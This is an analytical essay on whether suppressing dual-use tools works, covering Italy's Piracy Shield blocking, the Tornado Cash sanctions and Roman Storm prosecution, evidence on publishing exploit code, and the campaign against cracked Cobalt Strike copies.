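Live sport makes mistaken blocks more likely because a block is useless once the match is over. Italy's Piracy Shield system began operating in February 2024, mainly to stop illegal football streams. Copyright owners enter the addresses they want blocked, and internet providers must act within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the provider checks a request beforehand.

*90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) documents how Italy's blocking also cut off legitimate sites. Within the first month, blocking one address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. That October, a copyright owner got an address blocked that Google Drive and YouTube were using. The authorities lifted the block after several hours, but its effects continued into the next day. In Spain, court-ordered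 blocking of football streams has also cut off legitimate sites that used Cloudflare.

Italy does not publish its list of blocked addresses, so the researchers used a list leaked online. They checked it against the regulator's lookup page and records from an Italian internet provider. By June 2025 it contained 10,918 IP addresses and more than 42,000 domain names. The researchers found that the blocks had disrupted hundreds of legitimate websites, which they describe as a minimum. Co-author Antonio Prado wrote separately that the blocks had also affected mail servers and services that protect websites from attack. One blocked address belonged to a Google service connected to a page that tells visitors about Piracy Shield blocks.

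Since October 2024, owners of blocked addresses have been able to ask the regulator to lift a block, but they must first find out about it. For the system's first year, nobody outside it could check on the regulator's website whether an address was blocked. Italy nevertheless extended the system to live films and television series in March 2025.

It is not clear how much illegal streaming the system has prevented. Sommese and colleagues did not measure viewing, but they found signs that streamers had moved to addresses not yet on the list. Many of the blocked addresses were rented, so a streamer could abandon one and rent another. When the researchers checked, nearly 99 percent of the blocked numerical addresses were still on the list, so a legitimate business that later rented one would be blocked too.

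## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software nobody could delete

Sanctions put pressure on the users of a service, while site blocking targets the route to it. In August 2022 the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency privacy program that North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money. Nobody, including the people who wrote it, could remove or change the program.

### What a mixer does

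Most people use Tornado Cash on Ethereum, a network that records payments in its currency, ether (ETH), on a public ledger. An Ethereum address works like an account number, except that anyone can look up every payment to and from it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, illustrates why people might want more privacy with the example of friends collecting money for a surprise party who don't want the guest of honour to notice the payments.

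Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides the link between payer and recipient. It has separate pools for fixed amounts, such as 1 ETH or 100 ETH. A user pays into a pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. Because every deposit in the pool is the same size, the ledger doesn't show which deposit a withdrawal came from. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal, while a pool with only one depositor provides no privacy.

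The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum network that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. A smart contract's developers can keep the power to change it or restrict who uses it, but Tornado Cash's developers gave up that power in 2020. After that, only a change to Ethereum itself could have stopped the pools, and about 7,500 computers maintained Ethereum's ledger.

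### What happened in August 2022

On 8 August the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control added Tornado Cash, including its website and pool addresses, to its sanctions list. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. Cambridge Judge Business School cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that about 70 percent of the money passing through before the sanctions was not illicit, so the Treasury's figure probably includes a good deal of lawful use.

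The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, but other people, including a cryptographer who used the code in his teaching, soon reposted copies. In September the Treasury said Americans could lawfully copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form.

Some cryptocurrency exchanges also began refusing transactions linked to the sanctioned addresses. Many people depend on exchanges to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, so someone who managed to use Tornado Cash without its website could still have trouble spending the cryptocurrency they withdrew.

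### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues collected every deposit and withdrawal in the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared weekly activity before and after the sanctions.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

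The last two rows are a rough measure of how many different people used the service, because one person can have many addresses.

Other estimates of the decline vary with what the analysts counted. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that inflows fell 68 percent in the first 30 days, according to FXStreet (2023). TRM Labs, another tracing company, compared February to July 2022 with the same months of 2023 and found a drop from over $2.8 billion to about $420 million (CoinDesk, 2023), which is a fall of 85 percent. Cambridge Judge Business School puts the fall in daily transactions at 97 percent.

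These are all before-and-after comparisons. Brownworth and colleagues describe part of their analysis as difference-in-differences, but the sanctions covered every pool, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. The slump in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 may also have reduced use anyway. Cambridge Judge Business School found that average daily transactions fell 48 percent across all Ethereum privacy services and blamed legal uncertainty, though the slump could account for some of that fall. The timing still suggests that the sanctions had a large effect. The market value of Tornado Cash's token, TORN, peaked the day before the announcement and fell about 60 percent within days.

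### How the pools could refill with fewer users

Brownworth and colleagues also report that the pools recovered after a wave of withdrawals in August 2022, and that most came to hold more than they had earlier. A pool can grow even as its use collapses, because its size depends on the difference between deposits and withdrawals. For example, if a pool's weekly deposits fall from 1,000 to 200 and its weekly withdrawals fall from 950 to 100, its weekly growth rises from 50 deposits to 100.

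The recovery was weaker than it sounds. On average, the three smaller kinds of pool together held about 2,360 ETH more after the sanctions than before, but the 100 ETH pool, which held most of the money, had about 4,310 ETH less. The "before" average goes back to January 2020, when the new service's pools were still filling up, so a pool could exceed it and still hold less than it did just before the sanctions. Withdrawals averaged 341 a week after the sanctions, while deposits averaged 307.

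According to Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising*, the pools held about two-thirds as much ether in August 2024 as they did at the time of the sanctions. Their dollar value had returned to its earlier level, mainly because the price of ether had risen.

### The companies that process transactions

An Ethereum transaction takes effect once it is in a block, a batch of transactions added to the ledger about every 12 seconds. Specialists called builders assemble most blocks, and participants called proposers choose which block to add. A builder can leave out any transaction, which gave opponents of Tornado Cash another possible way to stop it.

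At first, few large builders seem to have tried to exclude Tornado Cash transactions. The share of blocks containing them rose between September 2022 and December 2023. After a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders stopped including these transactions. For the rest of the study period, Titan handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the 12 leading builders. Titan had built about a tenth of all Ethereum blocks since it started in February 2023.

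Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. But when other builders refused Tornado Cash transactions, those transactions may simply have gone to Titan. The fall in the share of all blocks containing them was only marginally significant, but it was about four times as large when the researchers excluded Titan and a smaller builder, Faith. A user needs only one willing builder, and if that builder produces one block in ten, the average wait is about two minutes. Even if Titan had also refused, anyone could have become a builder and included the transactions.

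The proposers hardly changed their behaviour. The two largest, which proposed 40 percent of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. Blocks with these transactions had lower fees on average, so the researchers think proposers accepted them for philosophical reasons rather than for money. The lower fees make bribery unlikely, but some participants may just not have cared what was in a block.

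### Where the North Korean hackers went

The sanctions were aimed largely at the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. TRM Labs' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Widely Used Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* reported that North Korean hackers had used the mixer in ten recent thefts worth nearly $1 billion. In June 2022 hackers stole about $100 million from Harmony, a cryptocurrency service. By the end of the month they had sent about 35,000 ETH, or 41 percent of the stolen funds, through Tornado Cash, according to Fortune (2022).

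The Harmony theft also makes the sanctions look more effective in the short term. Money from the theft made up nearly two-thirds of all stolen funds entering Tornado Cash in the 60 days before the sanctions began, according to Chainalysis figures in CoinGeek. Those deposits would have ended once the hackers had finished laundering the money, even without sanctions.

TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* reported that North Korean hackers moved to other mixers, particularly Sinbad, after the August 2022 sanctions. Sinbad had operators and servers, and American authorities seized it in November 2023. By March 2024, the North Korean group Lazarus was using Tornado Cash again to launder more than $23 million stolen from the HTX exchange, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The tracing company Elliptic thought the group had returned because few large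 mixers were left, Security Affairs reported. The sanctions had persuaded these hackers to switch, but only while they had a good substitute.

Other attackers kept using Tornado Cash. Cambridge Judge Business School cites a 2025 study that found it in 78 percent of security incidents on Ethereum up to the middle of that year.

Sanctions on other services had very different results. Chainalysis found that payments to Hydra, an illegal online marketplace, fell to zero after German police seized its servers. At Garantex, a Russian exchange that stayed open, average monthly inflows more than doubled after the United States sanctioned it, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told DL News that sanctions had worked against services with a central operator, such as the exchanges Suex and Bitzlato, but that Tornado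 Cash was a more complicated case. Garantex is an exception to this pattern. Its customers may have had little reason to fear American law, whereas many Tornado Cash users evidently had reason to.

By late 2026 Tornado Cash was no longer under sanctions, but other services were prominent in North Korean laundering. US authorities blamed North Korean hackers for stealing $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the Binance exchange on 29 October 2026. The launderers passed more than $600 million through THORChain, which swaps one cryptocurrency for another, and $342 million through a service that combines many people's payments into one transaction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*. The FBI had asked THORChain's operators to block the hackers' addresses, but THORChain says it does not censor transactions. The companies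 that issued some of the stolen tokens could freeze them, and froze about $2.85 billion.

### When honest users leave

A mixer becomes less useful to criminals when honest people leave, because an investigator then has fewer possible deposits to match with each withdrawal. Several of those deposits may also belong to one person, which would leave even fewer people to hide among.

This is a particular problem for anyone laundering a large sum. Moving 35,000 ETH, as the Harmony hackers did, takes 350 deposits of 100 ETH. After the sanctions, pools of all sizes together received an average of only 307 deposits a week. A thief moving that much would make up much of the traffic, so investigators could more easily match deposits with withdrawals. The 100 ETH pool, the most useful one for such a thief, was also the one that shrank.

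Driving away casual users can therefore make a tool worse for the determined users who stay. Brownworth and colleagues did not test whether investigators traced more stolen money as a result, and the weaker anonymity did not stop Lazarus from returning to Tornado Cash.

The same thing can happen with other tools that depend on having many users. A film on a torrent site downloads more slowly when fewer people are sharing it. But DeCSS could decrypt a DVD no matter how many people stopped using it, and a downloaded AI model doesn't get worse when other people delete their copies.

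### The Fifth Circuit's ruling and the end of the sanctions

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury in September 2022. They lost in a Texas court in August 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Fifth Circuit based its decision on the wording of a 1977 emergency-powers law, not on whether code is speech.

That law allows the government to block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally stop others from using what they own. Nobody could stop anyone from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts, so nobody owned them and the Treasury could not block them. The Treasury also argued that they counted as contracts or services, which its rules treated as property. The court disagreed, because the software involved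 no agreement between two parties and was a tool rather than a service somebody performed. It said that if the 1977 law did not suit this technology, Congress would have to change it.

The ruling covered only the smart contracts that nobody could change, and the government can still sanction people and organisations. The developers gave up control of the pools in 2020. That made the pools impossible to take down and later put them outside this sanctions law. If the developers had kept the power to shut down the pools or exclude users, the Treasury would have had a stronger argument that somebody owned them.

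The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. A year later, it acknowledged in a report to Congress that people can use mixers for legitimate financial privacy, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*. Axios had found use of Tornado Cash rising months before the Fifth Circuit ruled, so the end of the sanctions can't fully explain the recovery.

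### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, continued after the sanctions ended. After a four-week trial in New York in 2025, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, that he conspired to launder money by knowingly helping criminals conceal more than $1 billion, and that he conspired to break sanctions by continuing to operate Tornado Cash after August 2022. In March 2026, prosecutors asked for an October retrial on both charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

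Storm says that he only wrote open-source code and did not control what people did with it. Prosecutors argue that he helped money launderers and profited from them. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, his lawyers said at an April 2026 hearing that maintaining a lawful service for ordinary users did not make him responsible for the criminals who also used it. The dispute extends beyond the unchangeable contracts because most people reached them through a website that someone still had to maintain.

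Storm had asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on all three charges, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She did not rule at the hearing but discussed dates for a retrial at the end of 2026. Storm remained free on $2 million bail.

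## Exploit code: whether publishing it helps attackers

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, for example to steal data or take over a server. The software's maker fixes it by issuing a patch, which each user has to install. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows how to use the vulnerability. Security researchers often publish such code and criminals can copy it, so people in the field have long disagreed about whether publication does more harm than good.

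### Whom to tell about a flaw

A researcher who finds a vulnerability can tell the maker privately and wait for a patch before telling anyone else (coordinated disclosure), or tell everyone at once (full disclosure). Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, professors at American business schools, describe the trade-off in an article for LSE Business Review. Full disclosure lets administrators protect their systems immediately, but it also informs attackers who did not know about the flaw. Coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start, but the maker may be slow to act without public pressure.

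Publishing exploit code is a separate decision from disclosing the flaw. A researcher can describe the flaw in words and keep the code private, or release the code some weeks after the patch.

In *VB2020*, Paul Litvak (2020), then a researcher at the security company Intezer, summarised the argument over free attack tools. Critics say that publication gives attackers free tools that they would otherwise have to pay to develop. A criminal who could never have written an exploit can download one. Supporters reply that new researchers learn from public tools, and that defenders use them to test their own systems and prepare for new techniques (Virus Bulletin, *VB2020 presentation & paper*, 2020). Some add that working code forces a reluctant software maker to admit a flaw is real. They also argue that capable attackers write their own exploits, so withholding code mostly hurts defenders.

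### Flaws with public code attract more attacks

Attackers favour vulnerabilities that have public exploit code. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) took vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018 and checked whether security sensors detected anyone exploiting them within a year.

| Vulnerabilities | Number | Share exploited within a year |
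|---|---:|---:|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With published exploit code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With an exploit built into an attack-testing toolkit | 283 | 37.1% |

The figures imply that about 2.4 percent of vulnerabilities without published code were targeted, so those with it were roughly seven times as likely to be targets. An earlier analysis by Kenna Security, whose software helps businesses decide what to patch first, also found a sevenfold difference, according to Cisco's *How Kenna Security Works*.

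But a serious flaw in widely used software attracts both researchers, who publish exploit code for it, and criminals, who attack it. Some of the sevenfold difference would therefore exist even if no criminal ever used a researcher's code.

The data contain plenty of evidence for this. Attackers exploited 21.2 percent of the Microsoft vulnerabilities in the sample, a higher rate than for flaws with published code, but only 0.8 percent of Google's and Apple's. Jacobs and colleagues built a statistical model that takes the maker, the type of flaw and the number of web pages cited in its public record into account. In simplified form:

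log-odds of exploitation = −6.18 + 1.50 (if code is public) + 2.44 (if Microsoft) − 0.89 (if Google) + other terms

If a flaw in a Microsoft product lets a remote attacker run code, and has three cited pages and no exploit in a toolkit, the model estimates an 18 percent chance of exploitation without public code and 49 percent with it. For the same flaw in a Google product, the chances are 0.8 percent and 3.3 percent. Public code raises the estimate considerably in both cases, but the product's maker affects it even more.

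Jacobs and colleagues suggest using the model to estimate how much the probability of exploitation would rise if someone released exploit code. The model can't do this reliably because its inputs don't cover how many people run the software or how valuable their data are, beyond what the maker's name indicates. The inputs also show whether exploit code exists but not whether it came out before the first attack, and researchers sometimes publish an exploit because criminals are already using the flaw.

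The sensors may also exaggerate the link. They mostly detect attacks using signatures, which are descriptions of known attack patterns. Signatures are easier to write with a working exploit to study, so attacks on a flaw without public code are more likely to go unnoticed. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, a 2023 paper by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues on a later version of the system, acknowledges that the sensors miss attacks without a signature. The sensors also can't distinguish a criminal's attempt from a researcher's test, although the team thinks tests are a small share of the recorded activity.

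Despite these problems, the scoring system is just as useful for deciding what to patch. A company only needs to know which flaws are likely targets, and public exploit code is a good warning sign whatever the reason.

### Publishing code before the patch

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, the seventh report in a series, tries to test whether publishing exploit code early helps defenders. Kenna commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse patching records from nearly 500 organisations alongside attacks that security devices had detected. The data cover almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020.

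Organisations took slightly longer to fix flaws when exploit code came out before the patch, averaging 63 days, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. If early code drove patching, those fixes should have come sooner. Signatures for detecting attacks also arrived later. Kenna suspects that surprise publication disrupts the cooperation through which software makers and security companies normally prepare.

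But attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. Kenna says it ruled out every other explanation for this shift, and concludes that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders.

That claim is too strong, because Kenna timed these attacks from the day the patch came out. If a maker takes three months longer to issue a patch, any attacks will look three months earlier, even if the attackers never saw the public code. Flaws with slow patches are also the ones where code is most likely to appear before the patch. The 98 days must therefore include some effect of late patches, which Kenna does not separate from the effect of publishing code. An earlier report in the series put the shift at 47 days, and Kenna notes that the figure grows as the study period gets longer.

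Kenna also compared exploited vulnerabilities with and without public exploit code. Those with code accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, those with public exploit code accounted for almost 30 times as much activity. This comparison is fairer because it involves flaws of the same type, but it still doesn't adjust for how many people used the software.

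Public exploit code was neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. About two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public exploit, which supports the view that many attackers have their own code, though some may have bought or borrowed it. Attackers apparently did not exploit four-fifths of the vulnerabilities that had public code.

### Earlier attacks, but perhaps not more of them

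*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure of vulnerabilities with limited disclosure, in which the maker or security companies are told first. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was larger when many other vulnerabilities were disclosed at the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

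But the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started earlier but ended earlier too. Mitra and Ransbotham think defenders had put countermeasures in place sooner, so attackers moved on to other flaws. They explicitly decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

This may not conflict with Kenna's finding that early code did not speed up patching, because the studies measured different things. Mitra and Ransbotham studied announcements of flaws, which may or may not have included code, and inferred the faster countermeasures from the shorter attacks. Countermeasures can include blocking suspicious traffic or switching off a feature, neither of which would appear in Kenna's patching records.

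Both studies found that attacks came sooner when information became public before defenders were ready. This is the best-supported conclusion in this research, though neither study randomly assigned how flaws were disclosed. The evidence that publication increases the total number of attacks is weaker because it comes mainly from comparing flaws that already differed.

An attack that comes sooner can still do more damage, because fewer systems have the patch. Organisations with small security teams are probably harmed most, because they are slow to patch whether or not researchers publish exploit code.

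### Who uses free attack tools

Litvak compiled a list of 129 open-source attack tools and searched malware samples and security reports for signs that attackers had used them, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). The list excluded commercial products such as Cobalt Strike. He looked for code that malware shared with the tools, and published an interactive map linking the tools to the groups that used them. The users ranged from low-level malware gangs to elite financial criminals and groups working for governments.

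The map shows that some of the most capable groups in the world use free tools. This weakens part of each side's argument, because critics worry most about unskilled criminals and supporters say that capable attackers have their own tools. A government-backed group can write its own software and still save months of work by downloading somebody else's. Some of the benefit of publication therefore goes to determined attackers, who would have managed without it but with more work.

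A map of which groups use which tools can't show what they would have done if the tools had not been public. The groups might have written or bought their own, or attacked fewer targets. The map probably also overstates how important public tools are compared with private ones, because analysts can recognise reused public code much more easily than code nobody has seen before.

That same weakness helps defenders. In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Litvak said he had a way to write detection rules that criminals using public attack code would find hard to evade. Intezer searched for programs that used one public code library and found many samples of tools belonging to Lazarus, the North Korean group, that almost no security software had detected. The search worked only because Lazarus had used the library instead of writing that part itself.

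### GitHub and the ProxyLogon exploit

GitHub has become the main place to publish exploit code, so its rules matter more than those of any other host. In 2022 researchers published 1,591 exploits there, compared with 196 on Exploit-DB, an older archive, and 94 in the testing toolkit Metasploit, according to the later paper by Jacobs and colleagues.

In early March 2021 Microsoft released patches for ProxyLogon, a group of flaws in its Exchange email server software, and disclosed that Chinese hackers were exploiting them. Many organisations had not installed the patches when a security researcher named Jang uploaded a proof-of-concept exploit to GitHub. GitHub soon removed it and told him by email that it broke the site's acceptable use policies, according to Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021).

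Security researchers accused GitHub, which Microsoft owns, of suppressing legitimate research because it concerned a Microsoft product. Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the code and working out how to detect it, while attackers went on exploiting the flaws on a large scale.

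No one appears to have measured whether the removal prevented any attacks. It could not have affected the hackers who were exploiting ProxyLogon before Jang published anything. It might have slowed down less skilled criminals who were waiting for working code, and even a few days' delay would have let more organisations install the patch. GitHub had a reasonable case for removing the code for those few days, but a much weaker case for removing it permanently, because the code became less useful to attackers as organisations installed the patch.

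On 29 April 2021, GitHub published *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, which proposed new rules distinguishing "actively harmful content" from code that researchers merely store on the site. SecurityWeek reported that many researchers disliked the first draft, and GitHub changed it before adopting the final version on 4 June.

GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits dual-use material, which is useful for both defence and attack. Researchers may publish exploit code even though criminals could copy it, but they may not use GitHub to directly support an unlawful attack. GitHub may step in when an ongoing attack uses the site to deliver exploits or malware. GitHub also said it would contact the owners of affected projects where possible, according to The Hacker News (2021).

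Under the 2021 policy, whether exploit code can stay up depends on how people use a particular copy, not on what the code can do. An exploit can stay up even while criminals are attacking the flaw it targets, as long as their attacks don't rely on the copy hosted on GitHub. Jang's code could probably have stayed up under this rule, unless someone could show that attackers were fetching it from his page. The rule protects research, but under it GitHub will do little about a criminal who downloads a file once and uses it elsewhere.

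### How quickly attacks begin

Withholding exploit code can delay attacks only if attackers don't already have a working exploit, and increasingly some do. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that exploitation in 2018 began an average of 63 days after the patch. The average was one day before the patch in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

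A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can pull the average below zero, so an average of minus seven days does not mean that most attacks come before the patch. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities. It covers 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June.

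| First evidence of exploitation | Number of flaws | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after publication | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

"Publication" here means an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the standard public catalogue. This is an imperfect starting point because some software makers warn their customers before the entry appears, according to VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

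Exploitation is getting faster by some measures but not all. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of these flaws exploited by publication day rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to about 29 percent in 2025, then fell to 23 percent in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation dropped from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a much shorter time, a median of five days in 2025, down from 8.5, between a flaw's publication and its addition to the American government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. That list is far smaller than VulnCheck's, which includes many flaws that attackers first used years after publication. Both companies sell security products, so they have some interest in alarming figures, although VulnCheck's 2026 report plays down several of the year's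 most alarming claims.

### Whether holding code back still buys time

Withholding exploit code can't prevent the first attacks on the 23 percent of flaws that attackers were already using on publication day, but it might still delay other groups. Help Net Security reported that in 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch, and three more did so after it. Those three could have worked from public code, the patch or the earlier attacks.

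Once a patch is released, a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw it fixed. Withholding exploit code after that delays attackers only for as long as they need to do this work, though an unskilled attacker could be delayed indefinitely.

Kenna recommends a delay between releasing a patch and publishing exploit code, and praised Google's Project Zero team for adding 30 days before it publishes full details of a flaw. Whether the delay helps depends on how fast people patch. The median company fixes only 15.5 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a month, according to figures cited by Jacobs and colleagues. In Kenna's data, organisations fixed half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. A 30-day delay therefore protects many people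 whose software updates itself, but hardly anyone running a large SAP system.

Waiting 30 days before publishing exploit code is probably still worthwhile, because the drawbacks are small. Security companies can receive the code privately in the meantime, though independent researchers may not get it.

### AI systems and the value of secrecy

An AI system that could turn a patch or a short description into a working exploit would shorten the delay further. It would help unskilled attackers most, because they currently depend on someone else to publish the code. If they could generate exploits themselves, researchers who withheld exploit code would mainly be keeping it from other defenders.

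The available counts of real attacks can't be used to test this directly, because they record which flaws AI helped to find, not who or what wrote the exploits. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance and knew of attacks on 14 (1.3 percent), which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in early 2026. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI. Of those, 126 had become published CVE entries, and VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on one.

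VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence. But its count of exploited vulnerabilities could include only findings with a CVE entry, so the one attack it counted is weak evidence about the other 23,000 or so findings. Attacks also often come to light months after publication, and VulnCheck expects to learn more as stronger models become widely available. The rate of exploitation would also be low if defenders were successfully using AI to find flaws and fix them quietly.

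*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Mandiant found malware that queried language models while running, but most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and technical failures. This assessment covers only 2025 and concerns breaches in general, not how long it takes to write an exploit.

VulnCheck's data give one reason to doubt that attackers have started exploiting new flaws much more widely. The number of published flaws was 45 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. Either the difficulty of writing exploits had not been holding attackers back, or few attackers were yet using AI to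 write them.

### Fixing the target instead of recalling the file

Exploit code differs from a DVD decryption program or a gun design because defenders can make it useless without removing it. Once an organisation patches the flaw, every copy of the exploit stops working against its systems, including copies on private servers that no court or host could reach, so nobody has to identify the people who downloaded it.

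A short delay is therefore more useful against exploit code than against DeCSS. If GitHub makes an exploit hard to find for a month, some of the systems it targets will no longer be vulnerable by the time attackers get it. A film studio that hinders access to DeCSS for a month gains very little, because the program will still decrypt the same discs afterward.

Patching works only if the maker issues a patch and users install it. Fifty-five of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 count were more than four years old when evidence of exploitation first appeared. Some equipment rarely gets updates, and industrial machinery is especially hard to patch. An old exploit remains useful against these systems as long as they stay in service.

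Patching would address only some misuse of an open-weight model. If criminals use a model to attack software, the software's maker can patch the flaws, which protects users against every copy of the model and against human attackers. No equivalent fix exists for people whose photographs have been turned into sexual images.

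## Cobalt Strike: the campaign against cracked copies

The security company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, one of the most popular programs for taking control of a computer network after using an exploit to get in. Security teams use it to imitate an intruder on networks they have permission to test. Criminals use pirated versions in ransomware attacks, in which they lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Since 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and several police forces have tried to suppress the pirated versions, mainly by shutting down the servers that run them.

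### How criminals came to use it

Cobalt Strike has two main parts. A small program called Beacon runs on the target's computer and takes instructions from a control server, which the intruder operates remotely. Criminals usually get Beacon onto a computer by emailing a malicious link or attachment, according to the National Crime Agency (NCA), the British police body for organised crime. They can then explore the network, copy data and install ransomware.

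A Cobalt Strike licence starts at about $3,500 per user per year, Information Security Buzz reports. Criminals avoid paying by using "cracked" copies, which are stolen older versions altered to run without a licence. The NCA says these have circulated on illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. It attributes their popularity partly to the legal product's training guides and videos, which let people with little money or skill use the software.

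Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries to ransomware spread with cracked copies. In the best-known case, attackers took over more than 80 percent of the IT system of Ireland's public health service in 2021. Microsoft also found hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies, so not all users were unskilled criminals.

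Fortra checks customers' identities before selling to them and makes them accept export controls and limits on use. None of this affects someone who never bought a licence. Fortra has also changed newer versions to defeat the methods used to crack older ones, but this does nothing about existing cracked copies. It asks file-sharing and social media sites to remove cracked copies when they appear. However, leaked source code for Cobalt Strike has also been available for a long time, according to the *2025 Year in Review* (2026) by Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers' servers. With so many copies in circulation, the campaign concentrated on the control servers.

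### A court order, repeated notices and a week of police action

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted an order to Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about cyberattacks. The three announced the order on 6 April. It let them seize domain names that criminals were using to store and share cracked versions of Cobalt Strike, according to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023). It also let them notify internet providers and national computer emergency response teams, who could take the criminals' servers offline and so disconnect the criminals from the computers they had infected. The case included a copyright claim because the criminals had altered code belonging to Fortra and Microsoft.

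Information Security Buzz says the 2023 action reportedly reduced the number of cracked copies online by 25 percent, or roughly 1,000 servers. Microsoft said the action was "not one and done" and expected the criminals to try to recover.

The partners kept sending notices. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, an update from early 2025, describes how the company repeatedly notifies a hosting provider until it removes an illegal copy, then watches in case the copy returns. Fortra has automated part of this work. By the time of the update, the partners had also seized more than 200 domains and redirected their traffic.

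Police took part on a larger scale in Operation Morpheus, led by the NCA and coordinated by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Between 24 and 28 June 2024, they flagged 690 internet addresses running unlicensed Cobalt Strike to 129 providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the addresses (86 percent) were offline. Both agencies published these counts. The investigation had begun in 2021 and involved more than 40 coordination meetings, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024).

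An 86 percent removal rate shows that most hosting companies cooperate when police ask, but it doesn't measure how many of the criminals had a new server running the following week.

### Fortra's figure of 80 percent

Fortra claims in its update that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80 percent over two years. It also says that the average time between detecting a server and getting it taken down dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

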